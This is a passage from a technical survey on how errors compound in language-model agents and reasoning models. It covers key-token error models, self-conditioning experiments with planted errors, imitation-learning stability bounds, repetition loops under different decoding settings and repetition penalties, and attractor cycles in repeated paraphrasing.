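Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a uniform error rate. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words almost determine:

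```
P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)
```

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 5% error rate each and no other errors. It would be correct 36% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. But the claim that accuracy decays more slowly than exponentially requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the length of the answer. In support, Arbuzov and colleagues cite evidence that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is constant, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They acknowledge that they haven't fitted their model to data.

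A long successful run doesn't settle the argument either, because some value of p will match any single horizon. In one of Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with thinking looked up and added 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The horizon formula fits this result with an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number. A test of the formula has to compare it with the whole curve of success against length. Miranda proposes such a comparison for models whose output a strict checker verifies, but reports no results.

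### Errors the agent can repair

A small Markov chain describes errors that the agent can repair. Suppose the stock list is either correct or incorrect. At each step a correct list goes wrong with probability 0.02, and the agent fixes an incorrect one with probability 0.08. As with the chain of work and repetition, the long-run share follows from the two rates: the list is correct 0.08 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 80%, of the time. From a correct start, the probability that the list is correct after t steps is

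```
0.8 + 0.2 · 0.9ᵗ
```

The chain's loop gain is 0.9 (1 − 0.02 − 0.08), because any deviation from the long-run 80% shrinks by a tenth at each step.

| Steps | Chance of no error so far | Chance that the list is correct now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 87% |
| 34 | 50% | 81% |
| 100 | 13% | 80% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 80% |

Both columns describe the same agent. The right-hand column matters to an owner who looks at the list once a week, while the middle column, which repair doesn't affect, matters to one who needs a flawless record of every sale. In the right-hand column, either halving the error rate or doubling the recovery rate raises the long-run figure to 89%. Asking the agent to review its own work helps only if the review corrects more entries than it makes wrong.

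Real agents make both recoverable and permanent errors. An agent can correct a list, but it can't take back an order the supplier has already shipped. If one error in twenty is permanent and the other figures stay the same, half of all runs will contain a permanent error within about 860 steps. That is much better than 34, but the decay is exponential again, and it depends almost entirely on the permanent errors. This is a reason to concentrate checks on actions the agent can't undo.

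### Errors that raise the error rate

Both models above assume that a mistake doesn't change the error rate afterward. But a mistake in the context could do more damage in two ways. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes "self-delusion", in which a model takes its own earlier text as input for later predictions, so a wrong figure leads to wrong conclusions. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that wrong output in the context may also act as a sign that the task is to produce more wrong output. This effect, called self-conditioning, would be worse because even unrelated steps would suffer.

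A simple model of it makes the error rate e depend on the share of earlier steps that went wrong:

```
e = e₀ + k · (share of past errors)
```

Here e₀ is the error rate with a clean history. If the rate settles, the share of past errors settles at the same value, so e = e₀ + k·e, and therefore

```
e = e₀ / (1 − k)
```

The loop gain for errors is k, and e₀ is the agent's error rate when its history is clean. With e₀ = 0.02 in both cases, the error rate settles at 0.04 when k = 0.5 and at 0.20 when k = 0.9.

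The average error rate can approach that level extremely slowly, because the share of errors over the whole run changes less with each step as the run gets longer. At k = 0.9, the average error rate is about 0.09 after 100 steps and 0.12 after 1,000, still far short of 0.20. Individual runs also differ widely. An error on the first step makes the share 100% and raises the next step's error rate to 0.92, so an agent that makes one early error can have a much worse run than an identical agent that doesn't.

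*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the sum of past errors instead of their share. Each past error adds a fixed amount c to the error rate for the rest of the run. The expected rate at step t is then e₀(1 + c)^(t−1), which keeps growing instead of settling at a fixed level. With e₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.05, it reaches 0.22 by step 50. By step 82 the formula gives a rate above 1, which is impossible. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and fits neither e₀ nor c to data.

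If correct steps dilute old errors, an agent's error rate depends more on the share of past steps that were wrong than on their total number. The two measures are proportional when only errors in the last N steps count. If each of those errors adds c to the chance of an error at the next step, the loop gain is c·N. With c = 0.05, the gain is 0.5 for a window of 10 steps and 0.9 for a window of 18. At 20 steps or more, the error rate rises until every step fails. Under this model, showing the agent less of its own history would lower its error rate.

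### Copying an expert

Research on imitation learning suggests why k might be positive. In imitation learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by copying recordings of an expert. The recordings cover only situations the expert encounters. A good driver rarely drifts onto the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back. A program that makes a small steering error ends up in a situation its training barely covers, where it is more likely to err again and drift further. Language models begin with similar training. They learn to continue human text, which contains few examples of a model's own mistakes followed by a recovery.

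For discrete actions such as tokens, the accumulated error is bounded. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step, as measured on the expert's path. The chance that it has left the path by step H is at most εH. Leaving the path can lose at most all H steps of the run, so the expected number of steps lost is at most εH². At ε = 0.0001 and 500 steps, that is 25 steps. The worst case therefore grows polynomially with the length of the run, not exponentially. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) also cites work by Foster and others which found that the usual loss function for training on text can remove the dependence on length in some settings.

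Robots steer with continuous quantities, and an imitator almost never reproduces an expert's angle exactly. The bound above is then useless, since ε is close to 1. Small errors are harmless only if their effects fade, and Simchowitz and colleagues express this with a strong form of incremental input-to-state stability. Take two runs of a system with different starts and different inputs. For some constant C and some ρ below 1, the gap between them must satisfy

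```
gap(t+1) ≤ C·ρᵗ · gap(1) + C · Σ ρ^(t−j) · (input difference at step j)
```

where j runs from 1 to t. If the system under the control of the learned policy has this property, errors don't compound. The extra cost in use is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error measured on the expert's path, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30 however long the run lasts.

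Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some tasks where the system is stable both on its own and under the expert, the error of every smooth, deterministic imitator still grows in the worst case at least as fast as 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. In one example that fits their construction, a sideways deviation in system A would multiply by 1.5 at each step, but a coupling to the forward direction pulls it back, so the system is stable if left alone. The expert's actions cancel that coupling and replace it with a sideways correction of −1.5 times the deviation. The expert never deviates sideways, so the recordings never show this correction. In system B, the right correction would be +0.875 times the deviation.

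A learner that copies what it sees cancels the coupling and has to guess the correction, a. Each step then multiplies sideways deviations by 1.5 + a in system A and by −0.875 + a in system B. No value of a makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives a factor of size 1.1875 in each system, so a deviation grows 31-fold in 20 steps. Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems but a poor imitation.

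The theorem assumes that the learner can't try out its policy or ask the expert for more help. Recordings varied enough to show the expert recovering from many small deviations also avoid the problem, and developers can get a similar effect by training a model on its own errors. The exponential result doesn't apply directly to language models, because tokens are discrete, but the point about which loop has to be stable still applies. Smooth running under a competent human manager is no evidence that the shop will run smoothly under an agent trained to copy one.

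### Robot policies

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured whether errors grow or shrink in simulated robot arms. The evidence comes from robots, but few studies have measured the gain of a learned policy's loop so directly. The twelve tasks included lifting an object, hanging up a tool and opening a drawer. Goyal altered one action by roughly the policy's typical error and tracked the gap between the altered run and an unaltered one. The arm either carried out the rest of its planned sequence without new observations or replanned at every step. When it replanned, the altered and unaltered runs used the same random draws so that chance couldn't produce the gap. Goyal classed a state as stable if the gap at least halved over the measuring window and as unstable if it at least doubled, provided that the direction of change was statistically clear.

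Over 24 steps without replanning, at most 5.5% of states were stable in any task, 3 to 31% were unstable, and the rest were in between. Replanning often stopped the gap from growing but rarely shrank it. A loop gain near 1 would produce this pattern, but the guarantees for imitation learning require stronger stability.

The results also depend on how long the gap is tracked. In recorded demonstrations of the lifting task, 21% of states were unstable over 24 steps, but 70% were unstable over the first 8, because the gap grew quickly and then levelled off. Some of that early growth may be the arm carrying out the altered action. An experimenter who disturbs a language agent and watches only the next few turns could similarly overestimate the gain.

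### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues tested for self-conditioning in language models with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each five-letter word in it. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The first experiment used two families of open models from 2025, Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion). The models answered without writing out any reasoning.

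All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. At a constant error rate, its accuracy would have to be as low as about 95% per turn to produce those odds. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the change from the last reported total was right, so that one wrong total wouldn't count against every later turn. This score fell as the runs went on, so new errors were becoming more frequent.

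To separate feedback from the effect of a longer context, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Control engineers measure loop gain in much the same way, by cutting the loop, feeding in a known signal and measuring how much comes back. In the share model, k is the slope of the error rate against the share of planted errors.

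Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so context length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The context was just as long, so the errors caused the additional loss.

Larger models stayed accurate for longer. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean. But their accuracy still dropped as the planted errors increased. In the share model, scale reduced e₀ without removing k. Reducing e₀ still helps, because halving it halves the level at which errors settle. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including patterns of mistakes.

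Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, which puts k close to zero. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still did worse after planted errors, so written reasoning alone was not enough. The thinking models differ from these ordinary models in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for succeeding at tasks rather than for producing likely continuations, and their reasoning from earlier turns doesn't stay in the context. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. The experiment can't show which difference matters, and it covers only one family of thinking models on one task.

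Removing history also helped Gemma3 12B, which continued for longer with a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns. Smaller windows worked better, as the window model predicts. This suits the task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, but in a shop agent with a five-turn window, the owner's spending limit would soon drop out of the context.

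Self-verification helped less. At each turn the experimenters told the models to check the last total and, if necessary, recompute the whole sum. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step improved in the early turns, but their accuracy then fell more sharply because the checking filled their context. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and some made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself. Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn gave Gemma3 12B only a small gain.

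Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see whether working agents fail in this way. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. These runs had no planted errors and no clean histories for comparison, so it is unclear whether an agent that repeats a failed search is copying its earlier mistake or never knew how to do the task.

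### A counter that keeps its error

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides a partial check on these results. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines and scored each part separately.

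The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. This is compatible with the failures on the running sum, because adding one to the previous number is much easier than looking up a value and adding two digits. It is also little evidence about the gain k, because if e₀ is zero, there are no errors to feed back and e₀/(1 − k) is zero for any k below 1.

Duplicate recognition got worse, from about 0.002 errors per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. Serval then counted only the steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, and the rate still rose on both machines. This suggests that something besides self-conditioning contributed to the rise, though the evidence is weak because only five late errors remained on each machine. Part of the rise comes from the task's design, since a code can't recur after 300 records until the run is that long. A rising error rate without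 planted errors is therefore not enough to diagnose self-conditioning.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, while copying codes and adding the two numbers were affected much less. A list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors but also broke the counter in every run. So a harness that adds helpful notes to each message may improve one part of the work and damage another.

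Serval also planted a single error at about step 100 by adding 10 to the count in the model's last answer. In all 20 runs the model went on adding one correctly, and the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The loop gain for this error was 1, since the deviation neither grew nor shrank. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

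In a harder test, the irrelevant text appeared before every record for 200 steps, and the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when each record also came with a reminder of the true count, and in 19 when filler of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable than one with every record. Of the 15 runs that received it, 5 never recovered, 4 recovered and stayed correct, 4 recovered for a while and then failed again, 1 recovered only briefly, and 1 ended too soon to judge. Relapses are to be expected at a gain of 1 when disturbances continue. In the 5 runs that never recovered, the model kept counting from its own wrong number even though the reminder had given it the right one.

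The reminders came from a program that had access to the true count. Serval's results show that the model can use such information at every step, but not that it can find the information itself.

### When errors count as an outside disturbance

The survey of language models in physical control systems treats model error as a disturbance from outside the loop. This is a fair approximation for the Qwen3 thinking models on the running sum, because their error rate at turn 100 barely depended on the errors in their history. It is wrong for the non-thinking models, whose mistakes made further mistakes more likely. At e₀ = 0.02 and k = 0.9, a test on clean contexts would measure a 2% error rate, while agents 100 steps into a run would average 9%.

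The mathematics of disturbances still applies if an engineer treats only e₀ as external and adds the rest to the loop gain. The engineer needs to estimate k by planting errors, preferably ones like the agent's own, since a model might respond differently to random wrong totals than to its own plausible mistakes. The estimate also needs more than two points on the curve, because if the error rate rises slowly at first and then steeply, the loop can have two stable error levels, and a chance run of errors could move an agent from the lower to the higher.

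A constant error rate isn't enough for input-to-state stability either. The 10 planted in Serval's ledger caused no further errors, but at a gain of 1 it persisted in full until the true count came in from outside.

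## Repetition loops in generated text and reasoning

The planted error in Serval's ledger stayed the same size and caused no new errors. Repetition can be worse, because each copy of a passage tends to make the next copy more likely. A model that writes the same sentence until it runs out of tokens has entered a limit cycle. Agents can also repeat a failed tool call turn after turn, but loops within a single reply are easier to study because no outside input interrupts them.

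### Why greedy decoding ends in a cycle

Greedy decoding, which is decoding at temperature zero, always picks the most likely token. With a sliding window and no outside input, generation is then deterministic and must eventually return to an earlier context and cycle from then on, unless the model ends its reply.

GPT-3 has roughly 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible contexts. If each context had a fixed successor chosen at random, the model would typically generate about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ tokens, the square root of that number, before repeating a context. Real models repeat much sooner, falling into loops of a few dozen tokens within a few thousand tokens.

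In most repetition loops, only the output repeats. Each step appends text to the context, so the context can't repeat exactly until the window is full. Each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the context, which is why short loops are so common.

### How a short loop takes hold

Suppose the shop agent writes "Candles are low, so check the list" and happens to begin the same sentence again. Attention heads are the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier tokens. Some, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. After "Candles", they raise the score of "are". Once the model has written "are", two tokens match the earlier sentence, so the score of "low" rises more. By the third copy, two earlier sentences supply the same next token at every step. Such copying is usually helpful, since an agent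 has to reproduce names, prices and order numbers exactly.

Holtzman and co-authors drew wide attention to the effect in 2020, when they showed that the probability of a repeated phrase grows with each occurrence (recounted in *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition reinforces a sentence more when its initial probability is higher. Greedy decoding produces such high-probability sentences, which may be why *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found the effect strong under greedy decoding and weaker under random sampling.

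The effect of repetition on a word's probability depends on position. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured the probability of a repeated word at a position away from the repeats in 13 models. It rose to an early peak and then fell again by the thirtieth repetition. Directly after the repeats, where three models were tested, it rose and levelled off. So repetition seems to reinforce continuing the run, and text that moves the model on to something else might weaken that effect.

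### How long a loop lasts

As long as the text stays in a loop, every future context is known in advance. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, used this fact to compute how long loops survive. Let q be the probability of the next token in the loop, and let Qₙ be the probability of one more complete copy when the context already holds n:

```
Qₙ = product of q over the tokens of the passage
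P(at least m more copies) = Qₙ · Qₙ₊₁ · … · Qₙ₊ₘ₋₁
```

If a 20-token passage has the same q at every token, then at q = 0.9, Q is 0.12, and the loop will probably end before the next copy is complete. At q = 0.99, it lasts another 4.5 copies on average, and at q = 0.999, about 50.

Chen and Wang put up to 200 copies of sentences and other short passages in the contexts of 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They measured the log-odds of continuing, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of continuing. The median rose steeply over the first few copies and ended between 6 (Llama-3.2-3B) and 18 (Gemma-2-9B). A log-odds of 6 corresponds to q = 0.9975.

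Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, can then make it impossible to leave the loop, because it discards every alternative once q reaches the sampling threshold. Chen and Wang call a loop locked when this happens at every position. With a threshold of 0.9, 71 to 100% of the passages were locked by the last ten repetitions, depending on the model. None were locked when the program sampled from the whole vocabulary.

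### "Wait, Wait, Wait"

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them many chances to fall into a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

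Every model looped at temperature zero, and smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family. The rate was 76% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 37% for the 32-billion version. Distillation trains a small student model on text written by a larger teacher. The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, against 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. These rates use a strict definition of looping. A looser definition that counted any 10 tokens that appeared 10 times would have put QwQ-32B at 49%, but nearly all the extra cases that Pipis and colleagues inspected were harmless reuse of a formula.

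Higher temperatures reduced looping in all nine models. They largely removed it in the OpenThinker family, although the students still produced much longer responses than their teacher.

Since a perfect student would loop no more than its teacher, Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in what the student learned. They propose that students become risk-averse when the useful next step is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step with probability 0.7 and restates something earlier with probability 0.3. If the student can't tell the useful step from four others, training pushes it to split the 0.7 evenly, giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating stays at 0.3 and becomes the most likely step, so greedy decoding restates forever.

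To test this, they trained a small transformer with 85 million parameters to navigate a graph with five branches leaving a central node. The training walks took the right branch or returned to the start with the probabilities above. Under greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the centre and reached the goal in only 5% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

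A different fault appeared when the training walks chose among the branches at random, which is easy to learn. The model should have given each branch a probability of 0.2, but it gave one or two a slightly higher probability, and this bias persisted from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding turned the bias into a fixed choice, so the model kept trying the same wrong branches and succeeded only 44% of the time. The second-ranked branch also tended to stay the same even though greedy decoding never selected it, so self-conditioning on past choices can't be the whole explanation.

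In the first setup, replacing one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop was enough to produce self-reinforcement. The probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop went on, whereas it stayed roughly constant when the training data had no endless loops. A little repetitive text in a real model's training data might have the same effect.

The evidence for a link to real models comes mostly from a few transcripts. In one, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck restating how the problem forms two-letter words. From the point where the final loop began, all five greedy continuations by the student looped, while all five by the teacher made progress. Most models also looped more on hard problems, which is consistent with risk aversion. The exceptions were the two Phi-4 reasoning models, which often found the answer and then kept writing that they would now present it.

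### LoopBench and "Circular Reasoning"

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a test of 700 problems meant to provoke loops. Some problems require hundreds of decimal places and others require long logical deductions. They ran it on 20 open models and on six commercial services with thinking on and off. They distinguish numerical loops, in which a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total, from statement loops, in which sentences recur.

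The open models ran at three settings, always with a mild repetition penalty. These are the shares of responses with either kind of loop:

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 29% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 62% | 22% | 25% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

Raising the temperature doesn't prevent all repetition loops. In Phi-4-reasoning, statement loops fell from 33% to 9% between the lowest and highest temperature settings, while numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%. The settings also differed in how many candidate tokens the sampler kept, so temperature may not account for all of these changes. At their default settings, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped in about 5% of responses with thinking on.

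Some numerical loops may be correct answers. One sample problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and if a model writes one token per digit, that answer would meet the definition of a loop.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping, which seems to contradict the AIME results, but their total combines two opposite trends. At temperature 0.6, statement loops fell from 10% in Qwen3-8B to 4% in Qwen3-32B, while numerical loops rose from 19% to 26%. The drop in statement loops is consistent with the findings of Pipis and colleagues, at least in this family. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) likewise reports that, in larger models, fewer failed AIME 2025 attempts kept resuming from a step already found to be wrong.

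In the proposed explanation, the model first reaches an impasse. Before a statement loop, models write many sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait", and the sentences repeat each other in meaning before they repeat in wording. Attention concentrates on the beginning of the context and on the most recent tokens. Duan and colleagues argue that once the recent tokens are all copies, the model mostly attends to copies and writes another. This fits the induction account, but they observed attention without altering it, so the concentration could be partly a result of the loop.

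Duan and colleagues try to break these loops by inserting a sentence that tells the model to conclude and answer. In control terms, the sentence is a deliberate disturbance meant to push the run out of the loop's basin of attraction. Depending on the model, 58 to 82% of runs stuck in statement loops finished their reasoning within 4,000 further tokens. The researchers didn't report how many of the answers were correct, and a model can follow an instruction to conclude even if it has made no progress on the problem.

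They also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to give the instruction before the loop starts, which raised completion rates to between 66 and 88%. The detector caught 64 to 76% of statement loops, typically about 45 sentences before they began, but it also flagged 24 to 34% of healthy runs. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced statement loops in only 6% of responses. If the detector's error rates carried over, five out of six alarms would interrupt healthy runs.

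### Is randomness a form of damping?

Model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Randomness gives a run a chance to leave the loop at each token, and the temperature determines how large that chance is. This isn't damping, because randomness doesn't pull the run back towards anything. When the loop token has a single rival, the program in effect divides the loop token's log-odds by the temperature. If those log-odds are 6 at every token, a run at temperature 1 will almost certainly escape within 3,000 tokens. At 0.6, the log-odds become 10, and the chance of escape within 3,000 tokens drops to 13%.

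Chen and Wang also found fewer loops at a higher temperature. They asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for 360 tables, lists and other structured texts each, with a limit of 3,000 tokens and the whole vocabulary available. At temperature 0.6, 53 of Qwen's outputs and 40 of Llama's looped until the limit, although none of the loops was locked. At temperature 1, 24 of Qwen's outputs and none of Llama's did. But Llama then produced only 47% of the items requested, compared with 66% under its default sampler, while Qwen did slightly better than before. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the share of 200 stories on which Qwen3-8B looped from 14.5% to 4.5%.

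How much it helps to escape a loop depends on what else the model is likely to write. In the graph task with slightly uneven preferences, the model at temperature 1 succeeded about 99% of the time and took no longer than a perfect learner. Greedy decoding had always taken the slightly preferred branch, while sampling also took the others. When the right branch was hard to learn, raising the temperature mostly hid the problem. Even after Pipis and colleagues added some exploration to the training walks, the model reached the goal in only 72% of cases at temperature 1, and its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. The results were similar for the stuck OpenThinker3 run. When they sampled 50 continuations at temperature 0.7, a useful insight appeared in one of the student's and 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, one appeared in eight of the student's.

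Raising the temperature as far as 1 seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on the tasks that Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. Qwen3.8-27B solved 61 to 64% of a set of programming problems with every sampler they tried. Above 1, accuracy depends heavily on the choice of sampler. Used as coding agents, Qwen3.5-9B models with top-p sampling resolved 46% of 50 software issues at temperature 1 and none at 1.5. A higher temperature flattens the token probabilities, so top-p must include thousands of unlikely tokens to reach its threshold, and the agent's commands turn into gibberish.

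A sampler called top-nσ avoided this and resolved 52% at both temperatures. It keeps tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. Temperature rescales the scores and their standard deviation equally, so it doesn't change which tokens are kept. If top-nσ keeps only the loop token at each position, therefore, no temperature can end the loop. Top-p has the same limitation in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, which by default applies top-p before temperature. Raising the temperature there may make other text more varied without ending such a loop.

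### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already written. This is closer to real damping, because the repetition itself produces the correction. Chen and Wang show that it works reliably only if the penalty keeps growing. Subtracting 3 from the loop token's score raises the locking threshold for top-p from q = 0.9 to 0.9945, but a model whose q climbs to 0.9975 stays trapped. In ten of their eleven models, a fixed penalty of 1 left at least 77% of passages locked. A penalty that grew with every earlier use of the token, counted over the whole context, left none locked at the end. This is an example of what control engineers call integral action, a correction that builds up for as long as an error lasts. They use it to overcome a constant disturbance of unknown size.

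The repetition penalty in Duan and colleagues' tests divides or multiplies a token's score by 1.1 no matter how many times the token has been repeated, so it's unsurprising that loops persisted.

DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is a popular repetition penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the matching passage. It restarts its measurement at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk to protect formatting. A stock list in a structured format has one of these marks every few tokens, so the penalty never gets large. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY in six models, and none had more than seven tokens between such marks. They added a penalty based on how often the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, the number of loops fell from 167 to 34, and the number that ran to the limit from 150 to zero.

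These penalties can also suppress legitimate repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations often reuse the same expressions. Using the counting penalty alone restored the accuracy, and only one of the 1,800 outputs looped to the limit. But it still interfered with copying. On a copying test, two models succeeded in 126 and 120 of 160 attempts with their default samplers, but only 76 and 62 with the counting penalty and 29 and 17 with DRY. For an agent that constantly copies product codes, these failures could be worse than an occasional loop. The penalties also depend on exact copies, so they can miss a cycle between paraphrases.

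### Training against repetition

Training can change the probabilities themselves. In the graph task with uneven preferences, Pipis and colleagues altered the training walks so that branches already visited became slightly less likely. A model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and succeeded every time. This removes the cause of looping, at least where a program can tell which actions are the same. In real reasoning, it's much harder to tell whether two paragraphs try the same idea. Rewarding success may not be enough either, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had some additional reinforcement learning, looped about as often on AIME as Phi-4-reasoning.

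Cardoso and colleagues used training to reduce loops in models that transcribe scanned documents. They fine-tuned five open models on correct transcriptions, then trained them on pairs of outputs in which the rejected one was a loop. The second step, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. It cut the rate of degeneration by up to 87.6%, and transcription quality held steady or improved. Their final 7-billion-parameter model degenerated on 0.4% of the test documents, and their final 3-billion-parameter model on 0.2%. Even one looping request could nearly double the computing time for a whole set of documents.

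Transcription is a favourable case for training against repetition because the right output is already on the page. A reasoning model sometimes has to restate a problem or go back a step, and training that penalized this every time might make it worse at finding mistakes. It is also unclear from the lower rate whether the trained models start fewer loops or leave them sooner. Planting copies in their contexts and measuring q, as Chen and Wang did, would distinguish between the two.

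## Attractors in repeated rewriting and model-to-model conversation

Suppose the shop agent rewrites its description of a candle every night, working only from the previous night's version. After a week or two, the text might start alternating between two wordings, a cycle that repetition penalties can miss. Researchers often call such patterns attractors, sometimes only because a loop ended in a recognisable state. Strictly, an attractor must draw in runs that start elsewhere and pull them back after a small disturbance.

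### What an attractor has to do

To test for convergence, an experimenter starts runs from different points and checks whether they end in the same group of texts. Two runs from the same start can also end differently, so the experimenter compares how often pairs from different starts end in the same group with how often pairs from the same start do. If the rates are equal, the start no longer matters. If pairs from the same start end in the same group much more often, the loop hasn't converged, even if each run looks settled.

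Agreement between runs also has to exceed chance. If one group contains 80% of everything a model writes, two unrelated runs will agree at least 64% of the time (0.8²) without any feedback. A good baseline is text that the same model produces from the same prompts without reading its earlier outputs.

Finally, a disturbed run has to return to the attractor once the disturbance ends. Under a replacing rule, with no notes or tools, the current text is the whole state, so swapping in a different text is the same as restarting from that text. A loop that converges from a wide range of starting texts will therefore also recover from any disturbance within that range. Under an appending rule, the disturbance stays in the context with everything that came before it, so experimenters have to test recovery separately.

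### Fifteen rounds of paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences with eight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, and 400 Chinese sentences with four. To compare two versions, they counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other and scaled the count so that identical texts have a distance d of 0. Their measure of a two-step cycle is

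```
τ = 1 − average of d(version i, version i−2)
```

On the English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

Versions two rounds apart resembled each other more than neighbouring versions did, so the odd-numbered versions formed one group and the even-numbered versions another. This is better evidence of a cycle than a high τ alone, because a text that had stopped changing would have a τ of 1.

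Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible, because the original is also a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. The replacing rule probably contributes, since a model that sees only wording B and has to change it may well pick wording A when nothing in the context shows that A has already appeared. Other reversible tasks gave similar results on longer texts, with τ at 0.86 for polishing and 0.87 for translating back and forth. Translation alternates between two languages by design, so its score shows only that successive versions in the same language were close.

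The chains also became more predictable. Wang and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each version from the one before it, and the earlier version from the later one. Both predictions improved over the rounds until they were about equally good.

This is good evidence that individual chains settle, but weaker evidence of an attractor, because each chain was compared only with itself. Chains from different sentences shouldn't converge anyway, since a paraphrase has to keep the meaning. A direct test would start chains from several wordings of the same sentence and check whether they all reached the same pair.

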